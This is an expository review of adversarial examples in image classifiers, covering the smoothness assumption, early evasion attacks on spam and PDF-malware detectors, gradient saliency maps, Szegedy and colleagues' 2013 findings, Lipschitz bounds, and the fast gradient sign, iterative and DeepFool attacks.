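# The sensitivity of neural network predictions to small input changes, and how it led to the study of unstable explanations

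## Why networks were expected to ignore small input changes (before 2013)

A neural network that labels images can label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy whose pixels differ by amounts too small to see. Researchers call the copy an adversarial example when the change is deliberate. Since 2013 they have studied how to produce such inputs, why they exist and how to train networks that withstand them. From 2017 this work led to a second line of research, on methods that explain a network's answer after the fact, for instance by marking the pixels that mattered most. These explanations can also change sharply after a tiny change to the image, even when the answer stays the same.

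Both findings ran against an expectation that machine learning researchers had mostly left unstated. Putting it exactly takes a few definitions.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a class. For an image the numbers are pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), so 150,528 in all, each usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function, most often the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces one score $S_c$ for each class $c$. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

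$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

The network predicts the class with the highest probability. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest probability, so a change must move the input across this boundary to change the prediction.

The loss measures how badly the output fits the correct label. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives the correct class $y$. This loss is close to 0 when $p_y$ is close to 1 and grows without limit as $p_y$ falls towards 0. Training uses backpropagation to compute the derivative of the average loss with respect to every weight, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that average.

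With the weights held fixed, backpropagation can also compute the input gradient, which consists of the derivatives of a score or of the loss with respect to each input value. Each entry gives the rate at which the function changes as that one value increases. Together, the entries give the direction in input space in which the function rises fastest. For a linear classifier with score $w \cdot x + b$, the input gradient of the score is the list of weights $w$ at every input, while for a neural network it differs from one input to the next.

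### Measuring a small change

A norm measures the size of a change $r$. Two recur throughout this literature: the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single input value, and the L2 norm, which is the Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}$. Two changes with nearly the same L2 norm can have very different L-infinity norms. Suppose every value of the 224 by 224 image moves by 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual 256-step scale. This change is hard to see, and it has an L-infinity norm of 8/255, or about 0.03, and an L2 norm of $(8/255) \times \sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 12.2. Turning about 49 pixels from black to white leaves white specks and gives nearly the same L2 norm, but the L-infinity norm is 1.

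The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input. If a function $h$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, then for every input $x$ and every change $r$

$$\|h(x+r) - h(x)\| \le L\,\|r\|$$

One can also take the largest ratio only near a single point, which gives a local constant. If the winning score leads the runner-up by $m$, and the difference between the two scores has Lipschitz constant $L$, this guarantees that no input change shorter than $m/L$ can reverse their order.

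The product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on the network's constant. Ten layers that each at most double a change could together multiply it by up to 1,024. The actual increase may be smaller, because a layer may shrink changes in the direction that the previous layer stretches most. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) therefore explain in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a small bound rules out harmful small changes, but a large bound does not prove that any exist.

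### The smoothness assumption

Around each training input $x$, a network was expected to give the correct class a high probability at every point $x + r$ with $\|r\| < \varepsilon$, for some small radius $\varepsilon$. Szegedy and colleagues found this assumption implicit in the arguments then made for deep networks, and noted that many kernel methods also rely on it. A kernel method classifies a new input by its similarity to training examples. With the common Gaussian kernel, the similarity is $e^{-\gamma d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between the two inputs and $\gamma$ sets the width. Unless $\gamma$ is very large, a slight change to the input barely changes any of these similarities, so the output barely changes either.

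Advocates of deep networks argued that a stack of nonlinear layers lets a model generalise to inputs far from anything in the training set, such as the same object seen from another viewpoint, which may have very different pixel values. They took for granted that the model would also behave well on inputs very close to the training examples, which seemed easier.

Researchers had decent reasons to expect networks to ignore small input changes. An imperceptible change to a picture of a car leaves it a picture of a car, so the function the network is supposed to learn is constant in a small region around each image. A network with a low error rate on new images seemed to have learned something close to that function, since those images differ from every training image by much more than an imperceptible change. Engineers also trained networks on deformed copies of the training images, partly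 to make the networks more robust.

The argument is weakest where it infers smoothness from accuracy. Test accuracy is an average over the images in the test set, whereas the assumption applies to every point within a small distance of an image. A space of 150,528 dimensions has far too many directions for a test set, or a batch of random disturbances, to cover. A network could be right on nearly all natural images, and on nearly all randomly disturbed copies, and still be wrong at particular points close to each of them. Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep networks behave this way.

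### Spam filters, malware and the gradient

By 2013, computer security researchers had been deliberately fooling classifiers for almost ten years. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, dates its beginning to 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues studied attacks on spam filters. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek followed soon after. The filters were linear, meaning that they gave each word a weight and used the sum of the weights to decide whether a message was spam. An attacker could get a message through with a few edits that left it readable, by misspelling the words with the strongest spam weights and adding words typical of legitimate mail. The weights of a linear classifier are its gradient with respect to the input, so an attacker who started with the words with the largest weights was following the gradient. Before 2010, defenders responded with filters that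 spread the weight more evenly over the vocabulary, so that an attacker had to change more words.

Many hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. In 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov found some support for this with a detector of malicious PDF files. The detector was a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the examples of both classes, and its Gaussian kernel allowed the boundary to curve. Their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of malicious files. They suspected that the curved boundary protected the detector because an attacker could not easily invert such a complicated transformation. Biggio and Roli consider this reasoning mistaken, because an attacker can follow the transformation's gradient, which gives the direction of steepest change, without inverting the transformation. The attack was also suited to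 linear classifiers, so its failure was weak evidence that the detector would resist stronger attacks.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, put the idea into practice the same year, with Šrndić and Laskov among the co-authors. Their classifier computes a number $g(x)$ that is positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. Starting from a malicious input $x^0$, the attack looks for the input with the lowest $g$ within a fixed distance:

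$$\min_x\; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

The algorithm takes a short step against the input gradient, projects the point back to the edge of the allowed region if it has gone too far, and repeats until $g$ stops falling. In a demonstration on handwritten digits, it turned a "3" into an image that a linear support vector machine classified as a "7", although the image looked only faintly like a 7.

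The main experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, each described by how often certain keywords occurred. The attack could add keywords but not remove them, because removing them tends to corrupt a file. With the detectors set to flag 0.5% of harmless files by mistake, adding 5 to 10 keywords got almost every malicious file past the linear machine. Evading the Gaussian-kernel machine took somewhat more. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker had no access to the detector's internals and instead trained a substitute on 100 files labelled by the detector. This was an early case of transfer, in which an input made to fool one model also fools another.

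Small neural networks with one hidden layer at first looked much sturdier because of a fault in the search. Far from the decision boundary, the network's output was almost flat, so the gradient was close to zero and the algorithm stopped after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the file towards known legitimate files, the search moved out of the flat region and evasion became much more successful.

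These results were compatible with the smoothness assumption for images. The attacker sought a confident mistake and could make large changes, up to a total of 5,000 grey levels across 784 pixels in the digit demonstration. Adding ten keywords was not imperceptible in any obvious sense either. The experiments showed that following the gradient leads to errors in nonlinear models as well as linear ones. They did not test how close those errors lie to an ordinary photograph.

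### Explanations from the same derivative

Meanwhile, other researchers were using the gradient to find out why a classifier had given its answer. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. The most relevant kind here is the attribution map, which scores each input feature by importance. Papers on images often call it a saliency map.

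The simplest saliency map is the input gradient. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) defined the explanation of a prediction as the gradient of the class probability at that input, and used it to find which parts of molecules made a model label them as mutagenic. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied the method to deep image networks in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). They reasoned that the class score is roughly linear near a given image, so the derivatives can be read like the weights of a linear model. For each pixel, they kept the largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels.

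The plain gradient is zero wherever the function is flat, even if the feature contributed a lot to the output there. Later methods mostly try to fix this defect. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input were set to zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, found that this product gives better maps than the gradient alone but still fails where the gradient is zero.

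Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with flat regions by starting from a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and averaging the gradient along the straight line to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference in output between the input $x$ and the baseline $x'$ that they are meant to explain. For example, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$, the plain gradient is 0, but the integrated gradient from a baseline of 0 is 1.

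LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), needs no derivatives. It samples inputs near the one in question, records the model's predictions for them and fits a simple linear model, whose large coefficients mark the important features. SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses the Shapley value from game theory. Features are added one at a time, in every possible order, and each feature's score is the average change in output when it is added. Exact computation is impractical for large inputs, so software estimates the values, in one version with a weighted form of LIME's linear fit.

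These methods measure slightly different things. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole output to $x_1$, while the Shapley calculation gives each number half. They concede that a preference for either answer is somewhat subjective, but argue that integrated gradients are the only method of their type to treat interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work produced counterexamples to this claim, and they prove uniqueness under other sets of conditions.

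The link between attack and explanation is closest for the plain gradient. An attacker who wants the network to miss the correct class $y$ moves the input in the direction that raises the loss. Since the loss is $-\log p_y$, its input gradient is

$$\nabla_x \text{loss} = -\frac{1}{p_y}\,\nabla_x p_y$$

The vector on the right, $\nabla_x p_y$, is the explanation that Baehrens and colleagues proposed. For a correctly classified input, the attacker's direction is this explanation with its sign reversed and its length rescaled. The match is less exact when the explanation uses raw scores instead of probabilities, because the loss also depends on the scores of the competing classes. Baehrens and colleagues themselves say that their gradients show how to move a data point to change its label, and Simonyan and colleagues describe their gradient-based map as showing which pixels need the least change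 to affect the score the most.

In an appendix to the 2009 paper, Baehrens and colleagues also gave an early warning about the explanations themselves. A single outlier in the training data distorts the model around it, and they observed that the gradient near the outlier is more sensitive to it than the prediction is. This is expected of a derivative, because a ripple in a function can be too shallow to change the predicted class but steep enough to change the gradient's direction. They blamed the model, which is already wrong around an outlier, and suggested averaging the gradients over a small cube around the point.

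## The first adversarial examples for deep networks (2013)

The discovery grew out of an attempt to explain a network's answers. Drago Anguelov, who led Christian Szegedy's team at Google at the time, recalls in an interview on the podcast *Gradient Dissent* that they wanted to locate objects with a network that only labelled whole pictures. They planned to backpropagate the signal for "cat" to the pixels to see which ones had caused it, much as a saliency map does. When Szegedy tried this, the network's answer changed to something like "giraffe", but the image looked the same. He spent about two months looking for a bug. The same thing happened on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and the team eventually realised that the effect was real.

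Anguelov places this around 2013. Szegedy gives the year as 2011 in another interview, Scale AI's *Christian Szegedy*, and says that he then set the examples aside for almost two years. He and his manager had planned a paper called "Blind Spots in Neural Networks". Wojciech Zaremba instead proposed a joint paper on several odd findings. It appeared in December 2013 as *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, without most of the other findings. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted the paper for its 2014 meeting and later made it the runner-up for its first Test of Time award (ICLR, 2024).

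One other finding has held up, and it also concerns explanation. To learn what a unit in a late layer detects, researchers would look for a common theme in the images that activate it most. Szegedy and colleagues found equally clear themes for random weighted mixtures of units. They concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's activations as a whole, not in single units. The evidence is soft because it depends on people judging whether images belong together. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* (2014) points out that people find themes even in random lists of words, so one would also want to know what themes they find in random sets of images.

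### Searching for the nearest wrong image

Take a classifier $f$, an image $x$ with $m$ values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label $l$ chosen in advance. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the shortest change $r$ that makes the classifier answer $l$:

$$\min_r\; \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps every pixel within its normal range, so the result is still an image. The attack that Biggio and colleagues published the same year fixed a maximum distance and looked for the most harmless-looking input within it. This method instead fixes the label and minimises the distance, so it is suited to measuring how close to a photograph the errors lie.

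The condition $f(x+r) = l$ is hard to work with, because a label changes all at once and has no useful gradient. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with the loss for the target label, which falls smoothly as the network gives that label more probability:

$$\min_r\; c\,\|r\| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

A larger penalty weight $c$ penalizes longer changes more heavily. If $c$ is very large, the best solution is to leave the image unchanged. If $c$ is close to 0, length adds almost nothing to the penalty, and the solution goes far into the target class.

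For a given $c$, they solved the problem with box-constrained L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno). This general-purpose optimization algorithm computes the gradient at each step and estimates the curvature from the differences between the last few gradients, which lets it choose better steps than plain gradient descent. The box constraint keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.

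A line search then tries different values of $c$. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, says that bisection can refine the result by repeatedly halving the interval that contains the best value. The original paper specifies the smallest $c$ that still produces the target label. This seems to be a mistake, because $c$ multiplies the length, so the shortest successful change comes from the largest such $c$. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) avoids this problem by describing a search for the $c$ that gives the example at the smallest distance.

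This procedure would find the exact minimum distance if the loss were convex, with a single valley. A neural network's loss has many valleys as a function of its input, so the search may settle in one that is not the deepest. Each success still proves that a misclassified image exists at the distance found, so the published distances are upper limits on the true minimum.

### How small the changes were

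Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the root mean square change per input value:

$$\text{distortion} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (x'_i - x_i)^2}$$

Here $x'$ is the altered image and $n$ the number of values. Multiplying by $\sqrt{n}$ gives the L2 norm.

Szegedy and colleagues also tested AlexNet, the convolutional network that had won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They chose photographs at random and altered them slightly so that the network labelled them all as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, or less than two steps on the 256-step pixel scale. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this is an L2 norm of about 2.5. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a norm about five times as large.

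They also succeeded with a network of about a billion weights trained on 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. A car detector built on its last layer stopped recognising cars after changes that were hard to see. For every network they studied and every image they tried, the search found an adversarial example close to the original.

The MNIST experiments were more systematic. The table gives the average distortion needed to reduce each model's accuracy on the training images to 0%. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights during training, and an autoencoder is a network that learns features by reconstructing its input.

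| Model | Test error on ordinary digits | Average distortion for 0% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, very strong weight decay | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder features with a linear classifier | 1.9% | 0.086 |

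The weakly regularised linear model needed about as much distortion to cause an error as the networks with hidden layers, so depth cannot fully explain the sensitivity. Stronger weight decay more than doubled the distortion needed but nearly tripled the ordinary error rate. The changes to these digit images are larger than those on ImageNet. A distortion of 0.06 over 784 pixels has an L2 norm of about 1.7 and looks like faint grey smudges around a digit that is still easy to read.

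The size of the adversarial distortion can be compared directly with the standard deviation of Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random number to each pixel. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times the adversarial distortion, made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%, where guessing would give about 10%. The direction of a change evidently mattered far more than its size, and random noise is almost never in a harmful direction.

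### Transfer to other networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether these errors depended on one network's particular weights by giving the examples made for each of the six MNIST models to the other five. The network with two layers of 100 units misclassified 20.3% of the examples made for the network with two layers of 200 units, and the larger network misclassified 6.6% of those made for the smaller one. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in either network, although it was larger than both adversarial changes.

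The linear model with very strong weight decay misclassified between 21.1% and 35.2% of the examples made for other models, but it already misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered training images. Only the 35.2% rate, for examples made for the linear model with medium weight decay, is clearly higher than that.

All six models had been trained on the same digits, which might have explained their shared errors. In a second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B on the first half and network C on the second. A and C had the same design, with two hidden layers of 100 units, while B had layers of 123 and 456 units. The researchers then altered the separate test images until network A misclassified every one, and tested all three networks on the altered images. The table gives the error rates.

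| Test images | Network A | Network B (same half, other design) | Network C (other half, same design) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Altered to fool A, distortion 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Altered to fool A, amplified to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |

At their original size, the examples caused only slightly more errors in network C than noise of the same strength. When the perturbations were amplified to 0.1 without changing their direction, the error rate was 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. Szegedy and colleagues also made examples for B and C. In the four pairings where examples made for a network trained on one half of the data were tested on a network trained on the other half, the amplified examples caused error rates between 22% and 50%.

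The likely reason amplification makes a difference is that the search stops at the shortest change that makes network A misclassify the image, which leaves the image just across A's decision boundary. Network C's boundary is slightly different, and many of these images are still on the correct side of it. A longer step in the same direction crosses both boundaries.

The published formula for the amplification contains an error. It divides the change by its L2 norm before multiplying by 0.1, which would give a distortion of only about 0.004. Szegedy and colleagues could have reached the stated distortion of 0.1 only by dividing by the root mean square of the change instead.

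The experiment shows that adversarial examples do not merely reflect the quirks of a particular set of training images. But it covers only small, fully connected networks on one simple dataset, and Szegedy and colleagues had no MNIST results for convolutional networks. Biggio and colleagues had already evaded a malware detector by attacking a substitute, but their substitute was trained on labels supplied by the detector, whereas network C was trained without network A or its training images.

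Since the errors seemed to be shared, Szegedy and colleagues tried training on them. They mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the training data of a network with two layers of 100 units, constantly replacing part of the pool with new examples. The test error on ordinary digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, a method that switches off random units during training. The gain appeared only when they also altered the outputs of the hidden layers and trained the layers above on the results. They gave no figure for how easily the new network could be fooled, so the experiment does not show that it was more robust. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) adds that the method was impractical at the time because each new example required its own slow optimisation.

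### Multiplying the layers' bounds

Szegedy and colleagues also looked for the source of the instability in the weights. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W_k$, adds a constant and applies the ReLU. The most by which the matrix can lengthen any vector is its largest singular value, written $\|W_k\|$. Adding a constant does not affect the difference between two inputs, and the ReLU never increases it. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most $\|W_k\|$, and for a network of $K$ such layers

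$$L \le \prod_{k=1}^{K} \|W_k\|$$

Pooling layers that keep the largest value in each patch cannot make a change larger either, so they don't increase the product. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018), Scaman and Virmaux say they believe this product was the first upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a neural network.

The published bounds are 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for AlexNet's five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for its three fully connected layers. Multiplying them, which Szegedy and colleagues did not do, gives about 790,000.

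What such a number guarantees can be worked out. Suppose the top score leads the runner-up by 10. The difference between two scores changes by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the change in the whole output, so the label is certain to survive any change shorter than

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{2} \times 792{,}792} \approx 0.000009$$

The changes in the ostrich examples had an average length of about 2.5. The bound is consistent with errors at that distance, but also with a network that has no errors within a distance of 100. If the product were 1, the same lead would guarantee that no change shorter than about 7 could alter the prediction, which would rule out an adversarial example at 2.5.

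The product is usually far too high, because the layers rarely all stretch the same change as much as they can, and a ReLU may cut the change off on the way. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give an extreme example with two units:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(1000x), \qquad z = \text{ReLU}(-1000y)$$

The product is a million. But $y$ is never negative, so the second unit always outputs 0 and the true Lipschitz constant is 0.

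Trained networks show the same gap. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even with two layers, so probably no efficient method works in all cases. For networks with only two inputs, they could estimate it well by checking a fine grid of points. A ten-layer network had a product of 19,248 and a largest slope of 17.1. On AlexNet, with different weights from those used in 2013, the product was 36 million, and a more careful calculation gave 5.5 million.

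*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) measured AlexNet's steepest slope at each of 500 ImageNet photographs. The largest was 1.44. This number is not directly comparable with the 2013 figure of 790,000, because the set-ups differ and a sample of images can only underestimate the Lipschitz constant. Even so, on 50 images, a step in the steepest direction of roughly 1% of the image's length as a vector was enough to change the label. Small changes to some 150,000 values add up to a long step, so a slope of about 1 is enough to change the label, and an enormous Lipschitz constant is not needed to explain it.

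A small product of the layers' bounds would guarantee that a small input change has only a limited effect on the output, so Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising those bounds during training. The product remains the easiest bound to compute, and according to *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), tighter methods still require much more computation. Kuang and colleagues cite overestimates by factors of 100 to more than $10^{20}$ in networks trained without regard to the bound. They also found that networks built and trained to keep the product small can compete with those that rely on the more computationally demanding methods.

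### The "pockets" hypothesis

Szegedy and colleagues tentatively explained how networks could do so well on new images if adversarial examples lie close to every image. They suggested that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of the input space that are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, but dense, "much like the rational numbers", so that one lies near virtually every test image. A number picked at random from the real line is almost certainly irrational, but there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. An optimiser that follows the gradient could find pockets that random sampling would miss.

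The first half of this idea fits the evidence. Test accuracy is an average, so it can miss such errors, and in the experiments random noise produced few errors in places where the search found one every time.

Taken literally, the comparison with the rational numbers is too strong, because the output of these networks varies continuously with the input. If the correct class scores higher than every other class for an image, the network also labels everything within some small distance of that image correctly, so errors cannot come arbitrarily close to it. Likewise, an adversarial example for which a wrong class scores clearly highest is surrounded by a small region of further errors, whereas every rational number has irrational numbers arbitrarily close to it. The experiments established that errors lie within a short but definite distance of the images tested.

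The MNIST results also include a case that pockets cannot explain. In a linear classifier, each class occupies a single convex region, which contains the straight line between any two of its points, so there are no scattered pockets of error. Yet the weakly regularised linear classifier failed at a distortion of 0.062, about the same as the deeper networks.

Errors can be close to an input yet hard to hit by chance even if the decision boundary is flat. Suppose the boundary lies at an L2 distance of 1.7 from a digit, which corresponds to a distortion of 0.06. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves the digit a total distance of about 2.8, but nearly all of that movement is parallel to the boundary. The component perpendicular to the boundary has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the noise would have to be 17 standard deviations from its mean to cross. An attacker who knows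 the direction needs a step of only 1.7. At the 2014 reading group recorded in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, David Choi suggested a related idea, that most points may be near some decision boundary because most of a region's volume lies close to its surface in a space of very high dimension.

Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that they did not deeply understand how often adversarial examples occur. They also could not explain transfer. The bounds on the layers apply to one set of weights at a time, and do not show why the same perturbation should fool two networks trained on different sets of digit images. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* replaced the idea of pockets with a simpler explanation, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models.

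## The linear explanation and the search for the smallest perturbation (2014 to 2017)

A digital image usually stores each value in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy reasoned that a classifier should therefore not respond to differences that small. They showed that a linear classifier with many inputs can still respond strongly to them, and argued that neural networks do so for the same reason.

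### How tiny changes add up

Take a linear classifier with score $w \cdot x$, leaving out the constant. Changing the input by $\eta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \eta$. If no entry of $\eta$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in size, the score rises most when each value moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign:

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w), \qquad w \cdot \eta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

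Here $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. The L-infinity norm of the change is $\varepsilon$ for any $n$, but the change's effect on the score grows with $n$.

For a 224 by 224 colour image, with its 150,528 values, suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.007. The aligned change moves the score by

$$0.007 \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 10.5$$

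If each value instead moves up or down by 0.007 at random, most of the contributions cancel. The change in the score then has a standard deviation of

$$0.007 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.027$$

The ratio between the two is $\sqrt{n}$, or about 388. If the score is one class's lead over another, a shift of 10.5 multiplies the odds between them by about 36,000, while a shift of 0.027 multiplies them by 1.03. The smaller shift fits the weak effect of noise in the 2013 experiments.

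The effect of an aligned change grows in proportion to $n$ only if the weights stay the same size as inputs are added. Networks with more inputs usually start training with smaller weights, of size around $1/\sqrt{n}$. For this image that is 0.0026, and the aligned change would move the score by only 2.7. That is still 388 times as much as a random change would move it.

### The fast gradient sign method

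Designers have made neural networks nearly linear so that they are easier to train. The ReLU is linear on each side of zero. A maxout unit, which outputs the largest of several weighted sums, is also piecewise linear. Engineers tune networks with S-shaped activation functions to stay mostly in the middle of the curve, where it is almost straight. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected an attack designed for a linear model to work on neural networks too.

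Near an input $x$, the loss $J$ is approximately

$$J(x + \eta) \approx J(x) + \eta \cdot \nabla_x J(x)$$

The input gradient now plays the part of the weights, so the most harmful change within the budget is

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x))$$

This method, called the fast gradient sign method, needs one run of backpropagation per image instead of the slow search used in 2013. It uses only the signs of the derivatives, whereas Simonyan and colleagues' saliency map uses only their sizes.

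The table gives the error rates that Goodfellow and colleagues reported on altered test images. The softmax classifier is a linear model, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The last row is for a radial basis function (RBF) network, which assigns high probability to a class only near a learned centre.

| Model | Data | $\varepsilon$ | Error rate | Average confidence when wrong |
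|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

These changes are much larger than the smallest difference a camera can record. On MNIST, moving all 784 pixels by 0.25 gives an L2 norm of 7, about four times the norm of the 2013 examples. Goodfellow and colleagues defended the choice by arguing that each pixel essentially records ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits easily. They also fooled GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.007, which matches the smallest step of an 8-bit image after the network's rescaling. They showed this on one picture and did not report an error rate.

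### Evidence for the linear explanation

The RBF network is the most informative comparison because it is the least linear model in the table. It still misclassified many altered digits, but its confidence on those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. Linear models become more confident as the input moves further from the training data, so if the linear explanation is right, networks should also give confident answers to meaningless images. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with images of Gaussian noise. A maxout network gave some digit a probability above 50% for 98.35% of the images. The softmax classifier did so for 59.8%, and the RBF network for none.

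They also tracked the scores of a maxout network as $\varepsilon$ grew along the gradient sign direction. The scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers filled a wide, unbroken range of $\varepsilon$ instead of the fine pockets that Szegedy and colleagues had suggested. Averaging the outputs of twelve networks barely helped, and an attack on the whole group still caused an error rate of 91.1%. A network trained on digits with random changes of ±0.25 still had an error rate of 86.2% under the attack. This fits the calculation above, since random changes mostly cancel.

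The same argument could explain transfer. A change raises the loss whenever it points broadly along the gradient, and networks trained on the same task may all learn something close to the same linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues compared a maxout network's errors on altered digits with those of a softmax classifier and an RBF network. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network both misclassified a digit, they chose the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues accept that the linear argument explains only part of the shared errors.

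### Repeated steps and the limits of linearity

If a network were linear over the whole range of the attack, one step would be enough. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, split the step into many small ones. Their basic iterative method moves each pixel by one level on the 256-level scale, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and trims any value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original:

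$$x_{k+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_k + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, y))\}$$

A variant moves the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, because some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so similar, such as two breeds of sled dog, that confusing them is not very interesting. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports results for Inception v3, an ImageNet network with an accuracy of about 78% on ordinary images. With an $\varepsilon$ of 16 levels, one step towards the least likely class reduced accuracy to 29.5%, and repeated steps reduced it to 0.7%.

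Their single-step results are also hard to reconcile with a fully linear network. Accuracy rose from 27.2% at an $\varepsilon$ of 4 to 29.5% at 16. In a linear classifier each class occupies a convex region, so an image that leaves the correct region along a straight line cannot return to it. Some of these images evidently did return, so the decision boundaries must bend within 16 levels of a photograph. The linear explanation works close to an image, but an attacker who goes further has to keep correcting the direction.

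### DeepFool: the distance to the nearest boundary

The fast gradient sign method fixes the size of the change and tests whether the label flips. For comparing networks, it is more useful to know the smallest change that flips the label. The 2013 search estimated this, but it took more than 50 seconds per image for one of the CIFAR-10 networks. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced a much faster method, which repeatedly applies the exact solution for a linear classifier.

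Take two classes and a linear function $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ whose sign gives the label. The shortest route from a point $x_0$ to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, which is the direction of $w$. Moving by $t\,w$ changes $f$ by $t\,\|w\|_2^2$, so the exact step to the boundary is

$$r = -\frac{f(x_0)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w, \qquad \|r\|_2 = \frac{|f(x_0)|}{\|w\|_2}$$

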